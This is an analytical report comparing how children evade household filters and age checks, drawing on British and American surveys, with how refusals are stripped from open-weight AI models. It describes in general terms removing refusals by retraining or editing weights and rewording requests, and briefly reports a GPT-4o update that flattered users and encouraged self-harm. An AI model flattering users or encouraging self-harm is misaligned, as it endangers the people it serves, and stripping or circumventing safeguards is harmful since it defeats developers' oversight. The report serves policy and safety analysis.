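# What Evasion of Household Internet Filters Predicts About Refusals in Open AI Models

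## How household filters and model refusals work

Household internet filters and AI model refusals are both barriers between people and things they may want. A household filter is software, or a setting on the family's broadband, that blocks categories of websites. A refusal is a trained response in which an AI model declines a request it classes as harmful, such as a request for help making a bomb. Parents, governments and companies depend on these barriers, and for each one we can ask how soon someone who wants what it blocks will get past it, and how many others will follow.

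The question is most urgent for AI models that anyone can download, because their developers cannot see what happens after the download. Blocked websites are easier to study. Researchers have surveyed children about them and tracked what adults do on the day a favourite site disappears. That evidence may also apply to model refusals if the two barriers are similar enough, which depends on where each one sits and who controls it.

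The comparison here concerns motivated users, who are actively looking for what the barrier blocks. Filters are also meant to keep children from coming across such material by accident, and a filter could do that well even if any determined teenager could get around it.

### Barriers in front of websites

Parents once had to install filtering software on each computer in the house. Britain's four big broadband companies, BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin, then agreed to filter at the network level, so that one setting would cover every device on the home's connection, according to the UK government's *Parents unaware of internet filters says report*. In 2011 the companies planned to ask customers to choose whether to use the filters. Pinsent Masons' *ISPs agree to activate pornography filters by default in Ofcom-overseen scheme* reports that they later agreed to switch the filters on unless the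 customer objected, and that mobile phone operators agreed to put adult-content filters on phones. Broadband customers could still turn the filter off. ISPreview (2020), a news site about British broadband, added that the filters had become notorious for blocking harmless websites, which gives even households with no interest in pornography a reason to turn them off.

Whoever pays the internet bill controls a household filter, whereas an age check is run by the website or app, which tests the user's age before letting the user in. Some checks only ask the user to tick a box or enter a date of birth. BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government, separates these from "advanced" checks, which use an estimate of age from a picture of the face, an identity document, a payment card, or a third-party verification service. Since July 2025,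 Britain's Online Safety Act has required services that children are likely to use to keep harmful content from them with "highly effective" checks, and a user's own statement of age does not qualify.

American states have moved the same way. By January 2026, 25 states had laws in force requiring pornography sites to verify age, and 16 states explicitly called for government-issued identification, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law 6–3 in June 2025.

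*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) describes how Pornhub, the largest pornography site, responded to most of these laws by blocking all visitors from the state concerned, including adults, instead of checking each one. This is a site block by location. The site reads the visitor's IP address, which identifies an internet connection and shows roughly where it is, and turns away addresses from the blocked states. Pornhub's two largest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws.

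A virtual private network (VPN) affects all three barriers, but to different degrees. Without one, a request for a web page goes from the user's device through the broadband company to the website. The company can see which site the user is visiting, and the website can detect the user's approximate location. A VPN service encrypts the traffic and sends it through its own server, often in another country. The online-safety organisation Internet Matters explains that the broadband company can then no longer see what the user is browsing, and the user appears to the website to be where the server is. Hiding the browsing weakens a filter that runs on the broadband network, and changing the apparent location defeats a block by location. A VPN doesn't change how old a user appears, so it helps with an age check only where the site applies that check to visitors from some places and not others.

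The number of VPN users is a poor measure of how many people are evading a filter, because VPNs have other uses. Employers require them to protect confidential work, travellers use them on public wifi, and eSafety's *What can a VPN do for me?*, a guide from Australia's online-safety regulator, presents them as an aid to privacy.

### Refusals in AI models

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what text the model produces in response to the text it receives. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story, compares the weights to the knobs and dials on a machine.

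Developers set a model's weights in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, they run an enormous amount of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not been trained to refuse requests.

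In the second stage, post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they do not. Refusals come mainly from this stage. If a developer rewards the model often enough for declining harmful requests, it becomes likely to decline similar requests, including many that were not among the examples. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both stages for two downloadable models. OpenAI first trained the models on trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, then taught them during post-training to refuse requests such as those for illicit advice.

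Refusal training does not erase what a model learned in pre-training. A model that declines to explain how to pick a lock has probably been trained on a good deal of text about locks, and its weights still hold what it learned. *Deep Ignorance*, from the open-model research group EleutherAI, treats refusal training as a way of suppressing knowledge rather than preventing a model from acquiring it. Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the pre-training text, as OpenAI did to some extent for gpt-oss, mainly with hazardous biological knowledge. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), such filtering is currently the safeguard hardest to remove after a model's release. But it does not make the model's refusals any harder to bypass, and a developer who wants a generally knowledgeable model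 cannot filter out everything that somebody might misuse.

How much a refusal matters depends on who has the weights. With a hosted model, the company keeps the weights on its own computers and users send it requests over the internet. The refusal is one safeguard among several. The company can also run separate filters over requests and answers, find out who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can undo changes to the model too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's hosted models. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version.

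OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. The smaller version is under 14 gigabytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, while the larger one needs a single high-end chip. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger version at over three million a month. Each download is a complete copy that runs without a connection to OpenAI, so the company receives no record of what people ask or what the model answers, and it cannot turn the copies off. On the day of release, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could retrain the models to get past refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

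Someone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals by training it further or by editing the weights directly. This tampering produces a stripped model, whose refusals stay off for every later user. A better-known trick is to word a request so cleverly that the model fails to refuse it. Clever wording also works on hosted models, but it has to work afresh each time, and the company can learn from it. Some companies let customers retrain a hosted model, which can also weaken its refusals, but the retraining happens on the company's machines and under its rules.

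A developer can publish additional filters alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues consider them trivial for the user to disable. Websites that distribute models have somewhat more power. Hugging Face, the best known, can take down a model stripped of its safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such removals as a significant obstacle to casual wrongdoers. A motivated user can still get a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere.

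Refusals are harder to remove from the largest open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that these models take substantial computing power and expertise to retrain, or even to run, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Their view deserves some weight, since several of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes large open-weight models. They are no more hopeful than OpenAI about controlling a model after release, because the developer cannot see misuse and nobody can take the model back.

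When a teenager gets round a broadband filter, it still works for a younger brother, and a parent who finds out can tighten the settings that evening. A website can replace a tick-box age check with a face scan. The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, has handed over both the refusals and the capabilities they restrict, and can improve only the next model.

### Getting past a barrier, and going elsewhere

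Suppose a fourteen-year-old works out on Monday how to play a blocked game on the school wifi. The first time anyone defeats a given barrier like this is the first break. Uptake is the number of classmates playing by Friday, which could be three or three hundred. People who call a barrier useless often have the first break in mind, while its defenders are thinking of uptake, so both can be right about the same filter.

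Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that the number of daily VPN app users roughly doubled to about 1.5 million after the age-check rules took effect in July 2025, then fell to 900,000 by November. BMG Research noted that it was unclear whether children or adults had caused the spike.

For an open-weight model, the first break is the first copy stripped of its safeguards, and uptake is the number of people who go on to use that copy or the technique behind it. The difference in skill between the two may be larger than it is at school, where classmates still have to carry out the trick themselves, if only by following instructions. Someone who downloads a stripped model doesn't have to remove anything. A single modification can therefore put a model with weakened safeguards into the hands of many users, as Tse and colleagues conclude, but whether it does depends on how many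 people look for such a model, find it and have a use for it. The International AI Safety Report's experts think many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and they worry more about a highly motivated few.

People can defeat a barrier's purpose by circumventing it or by substituting something it doesn't cover. A twelve-year-old who gives a false year of birth to join an app has circumvented its age check. If she instead joins a different app that never asks her age, she has made a substitution. British children commonly report doing both. A study that counts only circumvention will overstate a barrier's effectiveness, and one that counts only visits to the blocked site will overstate it even more.

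Brown and colleagues note that when the American laws took effect, many people had already been using XVideos or XNXX. Those sites ignored the law, so their users didn't need to circumvent a barrier or switch to another site. The economists use "noncompliance" to refer to this behavior by the websites. It limits what any barrier can achieve when only some suppliers put one up.

The same distinctions apply to AI models, though one case is harder to classify. Someone who meets a refusal is substituting if they switch to another developer's model that never had much refusal training, and circumventing if they strip the refusals from the original model. Downloading a copy that a stranger has already stripped is better described as circumvention, because it gives the person the original model's knowledge without the barrier. It feels like substitution to that person because they only have to choose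 a different file from a list.

### Two separate literatures

The evidence on filters covers age checks, location blocks and parental controls, so only some of it concerns filters in the home. The BMG survey is chiefly about age checks. Brown and colleagues studied location blocks, and their data cover adults only. They argue that the behaviour of people aged 18 to 24 offers some insight into teenagers, which is plausible but still an extrapolation. Evidence on parental controls is thinner. In one survey by the charity Childnet and the internet company Nominet, cited by the children's charity NSPCC, 16% of young VPN users said they had used a VPN to get around parental controls. A finding about one of these barriers does not automatically hold for the others, because deceiving a company with a false birthday carries different risks from defeating a parent's filter, which can lead to an argument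 at home.

No published study seems to compare the evasion of household filters with the removal of refusals from AI models. The nearest work, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), compares authoritarian information control with the limits that developers build into language models. It also tests whether a refusal holds when the request is reworded without changing its meaning. It concludes that a refusal people can bypass makes the refused material harder to get but does not end access to it, which would apply equally to a broadband filter. However, the paper deals with state censorship rather than parental control, and its rewording test does not involve altering a model's weights.

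Any argument from household filters to open-weight models is an inference from two separate bodies of research on different questions. The inference is weakest where people's motives differ. Most of the people in the filter studies wanted pornography, games or social media, which very large numbers of people want, while the most serious fears about open-weight models concern the rare person who wants help with a weapon.

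## Surveys of how many children get past controls, and who teaches them

Most of the evidence on how children evade online barriers comes from asking them. In the fullest recent survey, carried out in May 2026 for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), BMG Research questioned 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 about age checks, VPNs and who had shown them what to do. Two other British surveys from the same year, one from the privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and one from Internet Matters, also cover younger children and parental controls.

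BMG recruited 2,029 of the children through online panels, to match the country's children by age, gender, nation and social class. It then added 270 who had used a VPN in the previous three months, to have enough VPN users to analyse, and weighted the results so that the additional children didn't inflate the totals. A parent answered some questions first and then handed the device to the child, except for 217 of the 16- and 17-year-olds, who answered without a parent.

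That handover may have made some children cautious. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report on children’s circumvention behaviours online*, Oli Buckley, a cyber security professor at Loughborough University, likened it to asking a driver to admit to speeding with a police officer in the passenger seat. Ekaterina Hertog of the Oxford Internet Institute also thought the true rates could be higher. But teenagers can also exaggerate, and BMG allows for errors in both directions. Ofcom has tried passively measuring 8- to 14-year-olds' use of pornography services, which doesn't rely on self-reports but still depends on which families agree to take part.

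### How many children succeed

In BMG's survey, 39% of children said they had got past an age check at least once, and another 14% said they had tried and failed. So 53% had tried, and about 74% of those had succeeded. The 74% is a share of children, not of attempts, so a child who failed five times and got in on the sixth counts as a success.

| Age | Succeeded | Tried and failed | Success among those who tried |
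|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 12 | 28% | 16% | 64% |
| 13 to 15 | 43% | 16% | 73% |
| 16 to 17 | 43% | 11% | 80% |
| All | 39% | 14% | 74% |

The last column is calculated from BMG's rounded percentages. Children get better at getting past controls as they grow up, or at least they report fewer failures. The middle column of ages is odd because BMG asked whether children had *ever* succeeded. A 17-year-old's answer should include anything she did at 14, so the total should keep rising with age. Perhaps today's 14-year-olds started earlier, or perhaps 17-year-olds have forgotten entering a false birthday years ago.

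Many children, by coincidence again 53%, also avoided age checks without having to defeat one: 37% had picked a website, app or game because it had no age check, and 34% had picked one because its check was easy to get around. Choosing a service without a check is substitution, and it was common even among 11- and 12-year-olds. Some of it was probably ordinary browsing, though. Among the children who chose such services, 32% mentioned online shopping, and BMG concedes that some may have been thinking of websites that don't need an age check.

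### Which checks they got past

Among the children who had got past a check, 63% had pretended to be someone old enough, 27% had used settings or tools to appear to be in another country, and 22% had used some other method. Children could choose more than one answer. BMG avoided the word "VPN" in this question so that it would not suggest the method to 11-year-olds.

BMG then asked the pretenders what they had done. The most common answer was giving a false date of birth, at 45%. Far fewer had used a relative's identification (11%), somebody else's (5%), or an altered image or disguise (6%). Only those last three methods would help much against an advanced check such as a face scan or an identity document. Together they make up about 22% of the pretenders, or roughly 5% of all children. A further 10% of all children had changed their apparent location, which can avoid even a strong British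 check.

The 39% therefore mostly measures how children treat weak checks. Junade Ali, a fellow of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, found the same pattern in BMG's data tables. Of a weighted 890 children who had got past a check, 301 had given a false date of birth and 93 had used a VPN to appear to be abroad. Both counts are probably too low, because they seem to come from the written answers, which many children declined to give.

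BMG did not establish that the successful children had beaten an advanced check, although 60% of them had met at least one at some point. Children also think the stronger checks work. Of those who had come across a request to upload government identification, 86% thought it effective at keeping out people their age, and 73% said the same of face scans. Most of those who had met a tick box thought it didn't work. These are opinions, and the stronger checks can fail. In one case that Euronews (2026) took from the Internet Matters research, a face scan estimated that a 12-year-old in a home-made disguise was 15.

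Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told the Science Media Centre that the problem was more that too many services had yet to adopt good age checks than that the checks were failing. Among children who had to prove their age, the share who met a "highly effective" check rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026, according to Ofcom figures in YouthLink Scotland's *Age Checks Helping Make Online Experiences Safer for UK Children*. But in Ireland, the campaign group CyberSafeKids found that YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram still relied only on users' own word about their age when they opened an account, according to The Irish Times' *Measures to keep young children from accessing online platforms failing, says CyberSafeKids* (2026).

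In its *Open letter issued to tech firms to strengthen age checks* (2026), the ICO, a British regulator, told platforms to stop relying on ages that children declare for themselves, because children can easily get round this. The 74% success rate is a reasonable guide to what happens when a barrier relies on motivated users to turn themselves away. It is a poor estimate for face scans and a worse one for barriers of a quite different kind.

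### Once, or all the time?

BMG's 39% includes both a child who gave a false birthday to join a game at nine and a child who evades checks every week. The survey does record how often children use VPNs, and 64% of those who have used one do so at least weekly. But the most common reason they gave was privacy, not getting past age checks.

The Internet Matters survey is more useful on this point because it covers a fixed period. *Are children safer online?* draws on this survey of 1,270 British children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. Fortune (2026) reports that 32% of the children had bypassed an age check within a two-month period. A fake birthday was again the most common method, at 13%, followed by another person's login, at 9%. In general, 46% of the children thought age checks were easy to bypass and 17% thought they were difficult.

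The surveys covered different ages and asked different questions, so finding that 39% of children have ever done this and 32% have done it in the past two months doesn't establish that most of those who do it do so fairly often. Borrowing a brother's login, for example, may count in one survey and not occur to a child answering the other. The two surveys are also not fully independent, since Internet Matters (2026) lists BMG among the polling companies it uses. For some barriers, frequency hardly matters, because one false birthday can keep an account open for years.

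AVPA, the trade body for age-check companies, responded to the same survey. Its *Response to Internet Matters report* argues that the results are less alarming than they seem, because the most common trick is to give a false date of birth. AVPA's members have a commercial interest in this argument, since they sell the alternative to asking for a date of birth, but BMG's larger survey supports them on this point. Surveys from companies that sell VPNs or parental-control software deserve less weight, because frightening numbers help sell those products and readers often can't see who took part or exactly what the company asked.

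### Ease, parents and deterrents

Among children who got past a check, 71% of those who pretended to be older and 64% of those who changed their apparent location found it easy. BMG asked only children who had succeeded, so the 14% who tried and failed could not report that it was hard.

Nearly two thirds of the children who had got past a check had a parent who knew about it. In 25% of cases both the parent and the child reported it, while in another 14% the child had succeeded and the parent was unaware. The true share may be higher, because BMG gives the whole sample as the basis for these figures, including the 217 older teenagers who had no parent taking part. Some of them may have been counted in the "unaware" group because there was no parent to ask.

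Ali found a mistake of this kind elsewhere in the report. BMG wrote that 15% of 16- and 17-year-olds used a VPN in homes where no parent reported one, compared with 9% of all children, and concluded that independent use was especially common among older teenagers. When Ali counted only the 16- and 17-year-olds whose parents had answered, the figure fell to 9.3%, and the difference disappeared.

BMG also asked the successful children what might make them less likely to do it again. The most popular answer was a check that was harder to get around or seemed more accurate (44%), followed by the threat of a permanent ban from the service (40%) and a notice to their parents (39%). A better understanding of the risks and trouble with their parents were each chosen by 36%. BMG's summary wrongly says that a "large majority" selected each of the top three, when none reached half. Twelve percent said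 that nothing on the list would stop them.

Children's answers about what would deter them are weak evidence of what would work. But several of the common answers depend on somebody noticing the evasion, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

### Who teaches them

BMG asked the children who had got past an age check where, or from whom, they had found out how to do it.

| Source | Share of children who had got past a check |
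|---|---|
| Friends or people my age | 50% |
| I worked it out myself | 21% |
| Online videos | 18% |
| Older friends or people I know | 17% |
| Social media posts | 14% |
| Brother or sister | 11% |
| Group chats or messaging apps | 11% |
| Parent or guardian | 10% |
| Someone I know online | 9% |
| Another family member | 8% |
| An online forum or community | 8% |
| Another adult I know | 5% |
| Don't know | 2% |

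The summary of BMG's report says that 50% learned from friends their own age, but the main text says 59% learned from "friends or others their own age". The 50% comes from the first row of the table and is the correct figure for friends their own age. The chart in the PDF edition published by DSIT shows that the 59% is a combined total for friends of any age, which appears to add the children who learned from older friends and count anyone who chose both answers only once. The main text therefore mislabels the 59%.

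BMG says it asked all children who had got around age checks how they had learned to do so, and gives their number as 823, but elsewhere it counts 943 such children. The difference of 120 is close to the number of children, 5% of the sample, who claimed to have succeeded but then chose none of the methods listed. BMG probably didn't ask those children how they had learned. If some of them had invented their success, leaving them out makes the results on learning slightly more reliable.

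The percentages add up to well over 100 because children named almost two sources each on average. Only 21% said they had worked it out themselves, and some of those also had help. About 77% named only other people or media. BMG's combined totals are 33% for online media and 25% for family.

Most of these children were therefore following someone who had already got past the controls. Typing in a different year of birth takes little instruction, so in many cases a friend may have passed on something closer to permission, by mentioning that everyone lies on that form and nothing happens. This spreads a habit more than a skill, and BMG's question doesn't distinguish between the two.

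The children seeking adult content are more informative, because pornography sites in Britain now have to use strong checks. They were less likely than the others to have worked out a method themselves (14%). Of these children, 26% had learned from older friends and 28% from online videos, compared with 17% and 18% of all the children who had got past a check. They also relied more on strangers' posts. According to the PDF edition, 25% learned from social media posts, but the web edition gives the source as "social media posts or online forums". If the PDF is right, the comparable figure for all successful children is 14%.

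It is fairly clear that children who wanted the most restricted material depended more on other people's knowledge, but the reason is uncertain. Harder barriers may lead children to seek help beyond classmates who know only the birthday trick. Embarrassment could also play a part, since children can watch a video without having to explain why they want to know. BMG doesn't say whether the differences remain once age is taken into account, and it counts violent material as adult content along with pornography.

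In households with four or more children, 23% of those who had got past a check had learned how from a brother or sister, about twice the overall share. In the largest households, 54% of children had got past a check, compared with 35% of only children. Older siblings may explain part of this gap, since they are easy to ask and have recently faced the same barriers, but large families also differ from small ones in other ways.

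Only 4% of all children said that a parent had actively helped them get around an age check, but parents were the most common helpers in setting up a VPN. Of the children who had used a VPN, 37% had set it up alone and 41% had help, and more than half of those with help got it from a parent. Among children who currently use one, 43% said that a parent paid for it.

Among children who had help setting up a VPN, 48% of those in homes where no parent reported one got that help from a friend, compared with 31% overall. A few children in these homes had help from someone they didn't know. The no-parent-VPN group will include some older teenagers whose parents weren't surveyed, so it doesn't represent only secretive households. Children can get the same software through a family subscription or on a classmate's recommendation.

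Of children who had set up their own VPN, 71% had also got past an age check, compared with 33% of children who had never used a VPN. Woodward warned against concluding that the tool, or the skill needed to install it, made the difference, since children who want restricted content are more likely to get a VPN in the first place. Finding out whether technical skill changes what children see requires a comparison between homes.

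### How much of this is about filters at home?

Very little of it, as BMG's own numbers show. Start with the 26% of children who had ever used a VPN. Of those, 27% said they used it to reach certain websites, apps or games. BMG asked that smaller group why they needed a VPN to do so, and 40% said that their school or home network blocked the thing they wanted. Multiplying the three gives

0.26 × 0.27 × 0.40 ≈ 0.028,

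or just under 3% of all children. BMG also put the question about reasons to children who revealed later in the survey that they had used VPN-like tools, who were about 4% of the total. Starting from 30% instead of 26% gives 3.2%, so the answer barely moves.

That is around one child in a class of 30. The figure includes school filters, so the figure for home filters alone must be lower. But it leaves out children who got past a filter without a VPN, and those who said they used a VPN only to reach age-restricted sites, because BMG didn't ask them about blocked networks. In older research, Childnet found that 21% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN, and its survey with Nominet found that 16% of young VPN users had evaded parental controls. If both figures describe the same group of VPN users, that is again about 3% of children.

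The ICO asked directly about parental controls in a survey of more than 4,000 children aged eight to 17 and their parents. MLex's *Over half of children would bypass age checks* (2026) dates the survey to 19 August 2026. Turner, in *Children Easily Bypassing Parental Controls, ICO Finds*, reports that 91% of parents used parental controls or monitoring tools and that 41% of children had tried to get around them. Of the children who had tried, 49% found it easy, or about 20% of all children surveyed.

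The 3% and 41% figures conflict less than they appear to, because the ICO counted attempts by any method, including failed ones, and its "controls or monitoring tools" can cover much more than a website filter. For example, the 41% would include a boy who finds a way to keep playing after his screen-time limit runs out, even if his household has never blocked a website. Neither survey provides the most useful figure, the share of children with a working filter at home who regularly get past it. That share probably lies somewhere in the wide range between 3% and 41%.

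The ICO figures allow a rough comparison with age checks. About half of the children who tried to evade a parent's tools found it easy. The rest must include some who failed and some who succeeded with effort, so the overall success rate could be close to the 74% for age checks or well below it. Parents in the ICO's separate interviews with 30 families mostly found the controls hard to maintain, especially as their children grew older and found new ways around them.

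The ICO also looked at parents who help children get around age limits. Turner reports that 52% of children said they would find a way past an age check if they wanted to use a service, rising to 64% among those whose parent had already helped them get around an age limit. Turner also reports that 31% of parents said they had given such help, but Research Live's *ICO finds growing gap between parental confidence and reality of children online* gives 31% as the share of children who had bypassed age checks themselves. Turner's version fits the surrounding figures better because it gives the share of parents who had helped, but Research Live's can't be ruled out because it would be close to the 32% in the Internet Matters survey.

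If Turner is right, parents admit to helping far more often than the children BMG surveyed say their parents help. The two questions may have measured different things. A mother who enters a false birthday so her ten-year-old can join the family's group chat has helped the child get around an age limit, but the child may never have noticed there was one. On Turner's figures, about 47% of the children whose parents had not helped would still find a way past a check, so a parent's example can explain only part of children's willingness to do so.

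BMG's question about who taught children to get past controls covered only age checks. Friends, siblings and videos could plausibly teach a child to get past a home filter in much the same way. The share who learned from a parent, 10% for age checks, would presumably be smaller, because parents would be helping a child get around their own rule rather than a website's.

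## Filtered and unfiltered homes compared

In *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (2017), Przybylski and Nash compared British homes with and without filters. They did not find that teenagers in filtered homes saw less of the material filters are meant to block, or that the exceptions were mostly teenagers who knew how to turn the filter off. We would expect both patterns if technical skill were what defeated household filters.

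### Knowing how to turn the filter off

The two Oxford researchers used an Ofcom survey from spring 2015, in which interviewers spoke separately to 515 adolescents aged 12 to 15 and a caregiver of each. Of the caregivers, 115 said they used their broadband company's filter, 277 said they did not and 123 didn't know. The adolescents said whether any of seven unpleasant things had happened to them online in the past year, such as being cheated out of money or seeing something sexual that made them uncomfortable. Only 49 adolescents (9.6%) said they knew how to "unset" filters that block websites.

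The table gives the share of adolescents who had at least one unpleasant experience. It excludes homes where the caregiver's answer was missing or unclear.

| | Filter at home | No filter at home |
|---|---|---|
| Could not turn filters off | 21 of 95 (22%) | 30 of 227 (13%) |
| Could turn filters off | 3 of 12 (25%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |

Filters showed no protective effect. Adolescents in filtered homes who couldn't turn the filter off fared slightly worse than their counterparts in unfiltered homes, though they should have been well protected if trouble came mainly from turning it off. Of the 24 adolescents in filtered homes who had a bad experience, 21 did not know how to turn a filter off, so they must have run into trouble some other way.

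The comparison between skilled and unskilled adolescents is much weaker, because only 12 skilled adolescents lived with a filter. If one more of them had had a bad experience, their rate would have risen from 25% to 33%. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 57%. Przybylski and Nash detected no difference that depended on skill, but they could have detected only a very large one.

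The list of unpleasant experiences is also a poor test of filters. The most common was contact from a stranger who wanted to be friends, which a website filter isn't designed to stop. Only 2% of the adolescents had seen sexual material that made them uncomfortable, and a boy who turned off the filter to watch pornography and enjoyed it would not have counted as having an unpleasant experience. The study is therefore decent evidence that skill is not the main reason filters fail to prevent bad experiences. Testing whether this holds for motivated users would require a survey that also counts the things they wanted to see.

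### Fifteen homes for one child

*Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), Przybylski and Nash's next paper, covers exposure to sexual material whether or not it was welcome. It begins with data from 13,176 pairs of caregivers and children aged 11 to 16, interviewed in 2010 across 25 countries, mostly in the European Union. The children wrote down what they had seen in the past year and sealed their answers in an envelope.

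To judge whether any benefit was worth having, the researchers adapted a measure from medicine, the number of patients a doctor must treat for one more of them to benefit. Their number needed to filter is the number of homes that must use a filter for one child to avoid seeing sexual material who would otherwise have seen it. It equals one divided by the difference in risk. About 23.2% of children in unfiltered homes had seen sexual material of some kind, against 16.5% in filtered homes, so the calculation is

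1 ÷ (0.232 − 0.165) ≈ 15.

| Material seen in the past year | No filter | Filter | Number needed to filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone naked | 17.3% | 11.6% | 17 |
| People having sex | 12.8% | 8.6% | 24 |
| Someone's "private parts" | 11.8% | 8.0% | 26 |
| Violent sex | 3.7% | 2.4% | 77 |
| Any of these | 23.2% | 16.5% | 15 |

The percentages come from the paper's counts. Przybylski and Nash had set a standard that filters should protect at least one child for every 10 homes using them, and filters failed to meet it for every type of material.

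The number needed to filter makes the filters look worse at blocking violent material than they were. Children in filtered homes were about a third less likely to have seen each of the four types of sexual material. The number ranges from 17 to 77, and is highest for violent sex because few children had seen it, so there was less for a filter to prevent. In the paper, filtering also explained less than 0.5% of the variation in whether children had seen sexual material, but even a perfect filter in the same homes would have explained only about 7%.

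Some of the benefit probably wasn't due to the filters, because the comparison doesn't adjust for age. Parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to use a filter as parents of 16-year-olds, and 16-year-olds were nearly five times as likely as 11-year-olds to have seen sexual material. A rough calculation from the paper's age tables, assuming equal numbers of children at each age, suggests that age alone would produce a gap of about 3 percentage points. That leaves a little under 4 points for everything else, including the filters, and raises the number of homes to about 27.

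The second half of the paper is a British study of 1,004 adolescents aged 14 and 15 and their caregivers. The researchers preregistered it, publishing their plan of analysis before collecting the data so that they couldn't search for a favourable result afterwards. By then, filters were on by default for new broadband customers, and about half of the caregivers said they used them. Of the adolescents in filtered homes, 39.4% had seen sexual material in the past six months, compared with 39.1% in unfiltered homes.

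With a sample of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points either way. The result rules out a benefit as large as the 10 points Przybylski and Nash were hoping for, but it is compatible with the roughly 4 points that remain in the European data after allowing for age. They go too far in calling it conclusive evidence that filters did not work.

One British result was statistically significant, but it favored unfiltered homes. In filtered homes, 13.6% of adolescents had seen violent pornography, compared with 7.0% in unfiltered homes. It is hard to see how a filter could cause this. A more plausible explanation is that some parents turned one on after finding something alarming on a child's phone.

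### Older studies were kinder to filters

Before smartphones, researchers at the University of New Hampshire generally found that filters gave some protection. They ran two national telephone surveys of American internet users aged 10 to 17. In the first, from 1999 and 2000, a quarter had come across sexual pictures they did not want to see. Mitchell, Finkelhor and Wolak (2003), in *The Exposure of Youth to Unwanted Sexual Material on the Internet*, found such exposure 40% less likely among those who said their home computer had a filter.

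But when they used the parents' answers about the filter instead, the link disappeared. Parents and children often disagreed about whether there was a filter at all. The children may have known better what was on the computer they used, or perhaps a filter works partly by deterring children who know it is there. Both of Przybylski and Nash's papers rely on caregivers' answers. If many caregivers were wrong, some homes were put in the wrong group, which would make filtered and unfiltered homes look more alike than they were.

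The second survey, from 2005, produced the result most favourable to filters. Ybarra, Finkelhor and colleagues (2009), in *Associations Between Blocking, Monitoring, and Filtering Software on the Home Computer*, counted only unwanted sexual material that young people had seen on the home computer. Exposure was 25% in homes with filtering, blocking or monitoring software and 43% in homes with no protective software, or about one fewer child exposed for every six homes using the software. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of filters, because the homes without them also lacked pop-up and spam blockers, which seemed to help on their own. The software was associated with less exposure at ages 10 to 12 and 13 to 15, but not at 16 to 17.

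That age pattern would make sense if filters prevent accidental viewing but fail against people who seek out pornography. In the 2005 survey, 1% of boys aged 10 and 11 had looked for pornography on purpose in the past year, compared with 38% of those aged 16 and 17. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of Technological Interventions to Prevent Adolescents’ Exposure*, Turvey, McKay and colleagues (2024) held workshops in Melbourne with eight parents and four teenagers about two imaginary blocking apps. The participants thought the apps would be useful against accidental viewing but doubted they would stop anyone who was determined.

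The best direct comparison is *Unwanted and Wanted Exposure to Online Pornography in a National Sample* (Wolak, Mitchell and Finkelhor, 2007), which used the 2005 survey to separate young people who had only come across pornography by accident from those who had ever sought it out. Having a filter was associated with 40% lower odds of each, which doesn't support a clear division between accidental and deliberate viewing. The estimate for deliberate viewing is less certain, with a plausible range from 10% to 60% lower.

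Some of this could reflect differences between the families. Parents who install filters may be stricter in other ways, or have children who are less interested in pornography, and the researchers could adjust only for what they had asked about. Accidental and deliberate viewing are also hard to separate, since in about a fifth of the "unwanted" incidents in 2005, the young person had known the site was pornographic before opening it. Still, there is no good basis for saying that filters do nothing to reduce deliberate viewing. A filter may discourage a mildly curious 13-year-old who would look if it took one click but not if it took five.

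### How material reaches a child in a filtered home

A home filter covers only the devices or connection it is installed on. In Mitchell and colleagues' survey, about a third of unwanted exposures happened outside the home, mostly at school or in other people's houses, and the survey was done before smartphones were common among children. This probably helps explain why Ybarra and colleagues, who counted only exposure on the home computer, found a larger benefit than studies that counted exposure anywhere.

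Unprotected devices are still common. In January 2025, the Heritage Foundation's *Parents' Survey* questioned 1,001 American parents who used blocking software. About half said that their children used unprotected devices or that they weren't sure, according to a later paper from the foundation (2025). The foundation, a conservative think tank, uses the finding to argue that parents need more than filters. Mobile data is unlikely to fully explain the British result, though, because Przybylski and Nash's question in that study covered filters from mobile companies as well as broadband ones.

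Friends matter more for deliberate viewing than for accidental exposure. In 2005, young people who used the internet at friends' homes had 1.8 times the odds of having sought out pornography, after Wolak and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and many other factors. They found no such link for accidental exposure. Of those who had looked on purpose, 44% had done so with friends or other young people they knew. When asked how a teenager would get round the imaginary apps, Turvey and colleagues' participants suggested using an older device, turning to a sibling or friend, or persuading a parent to switch the app off.

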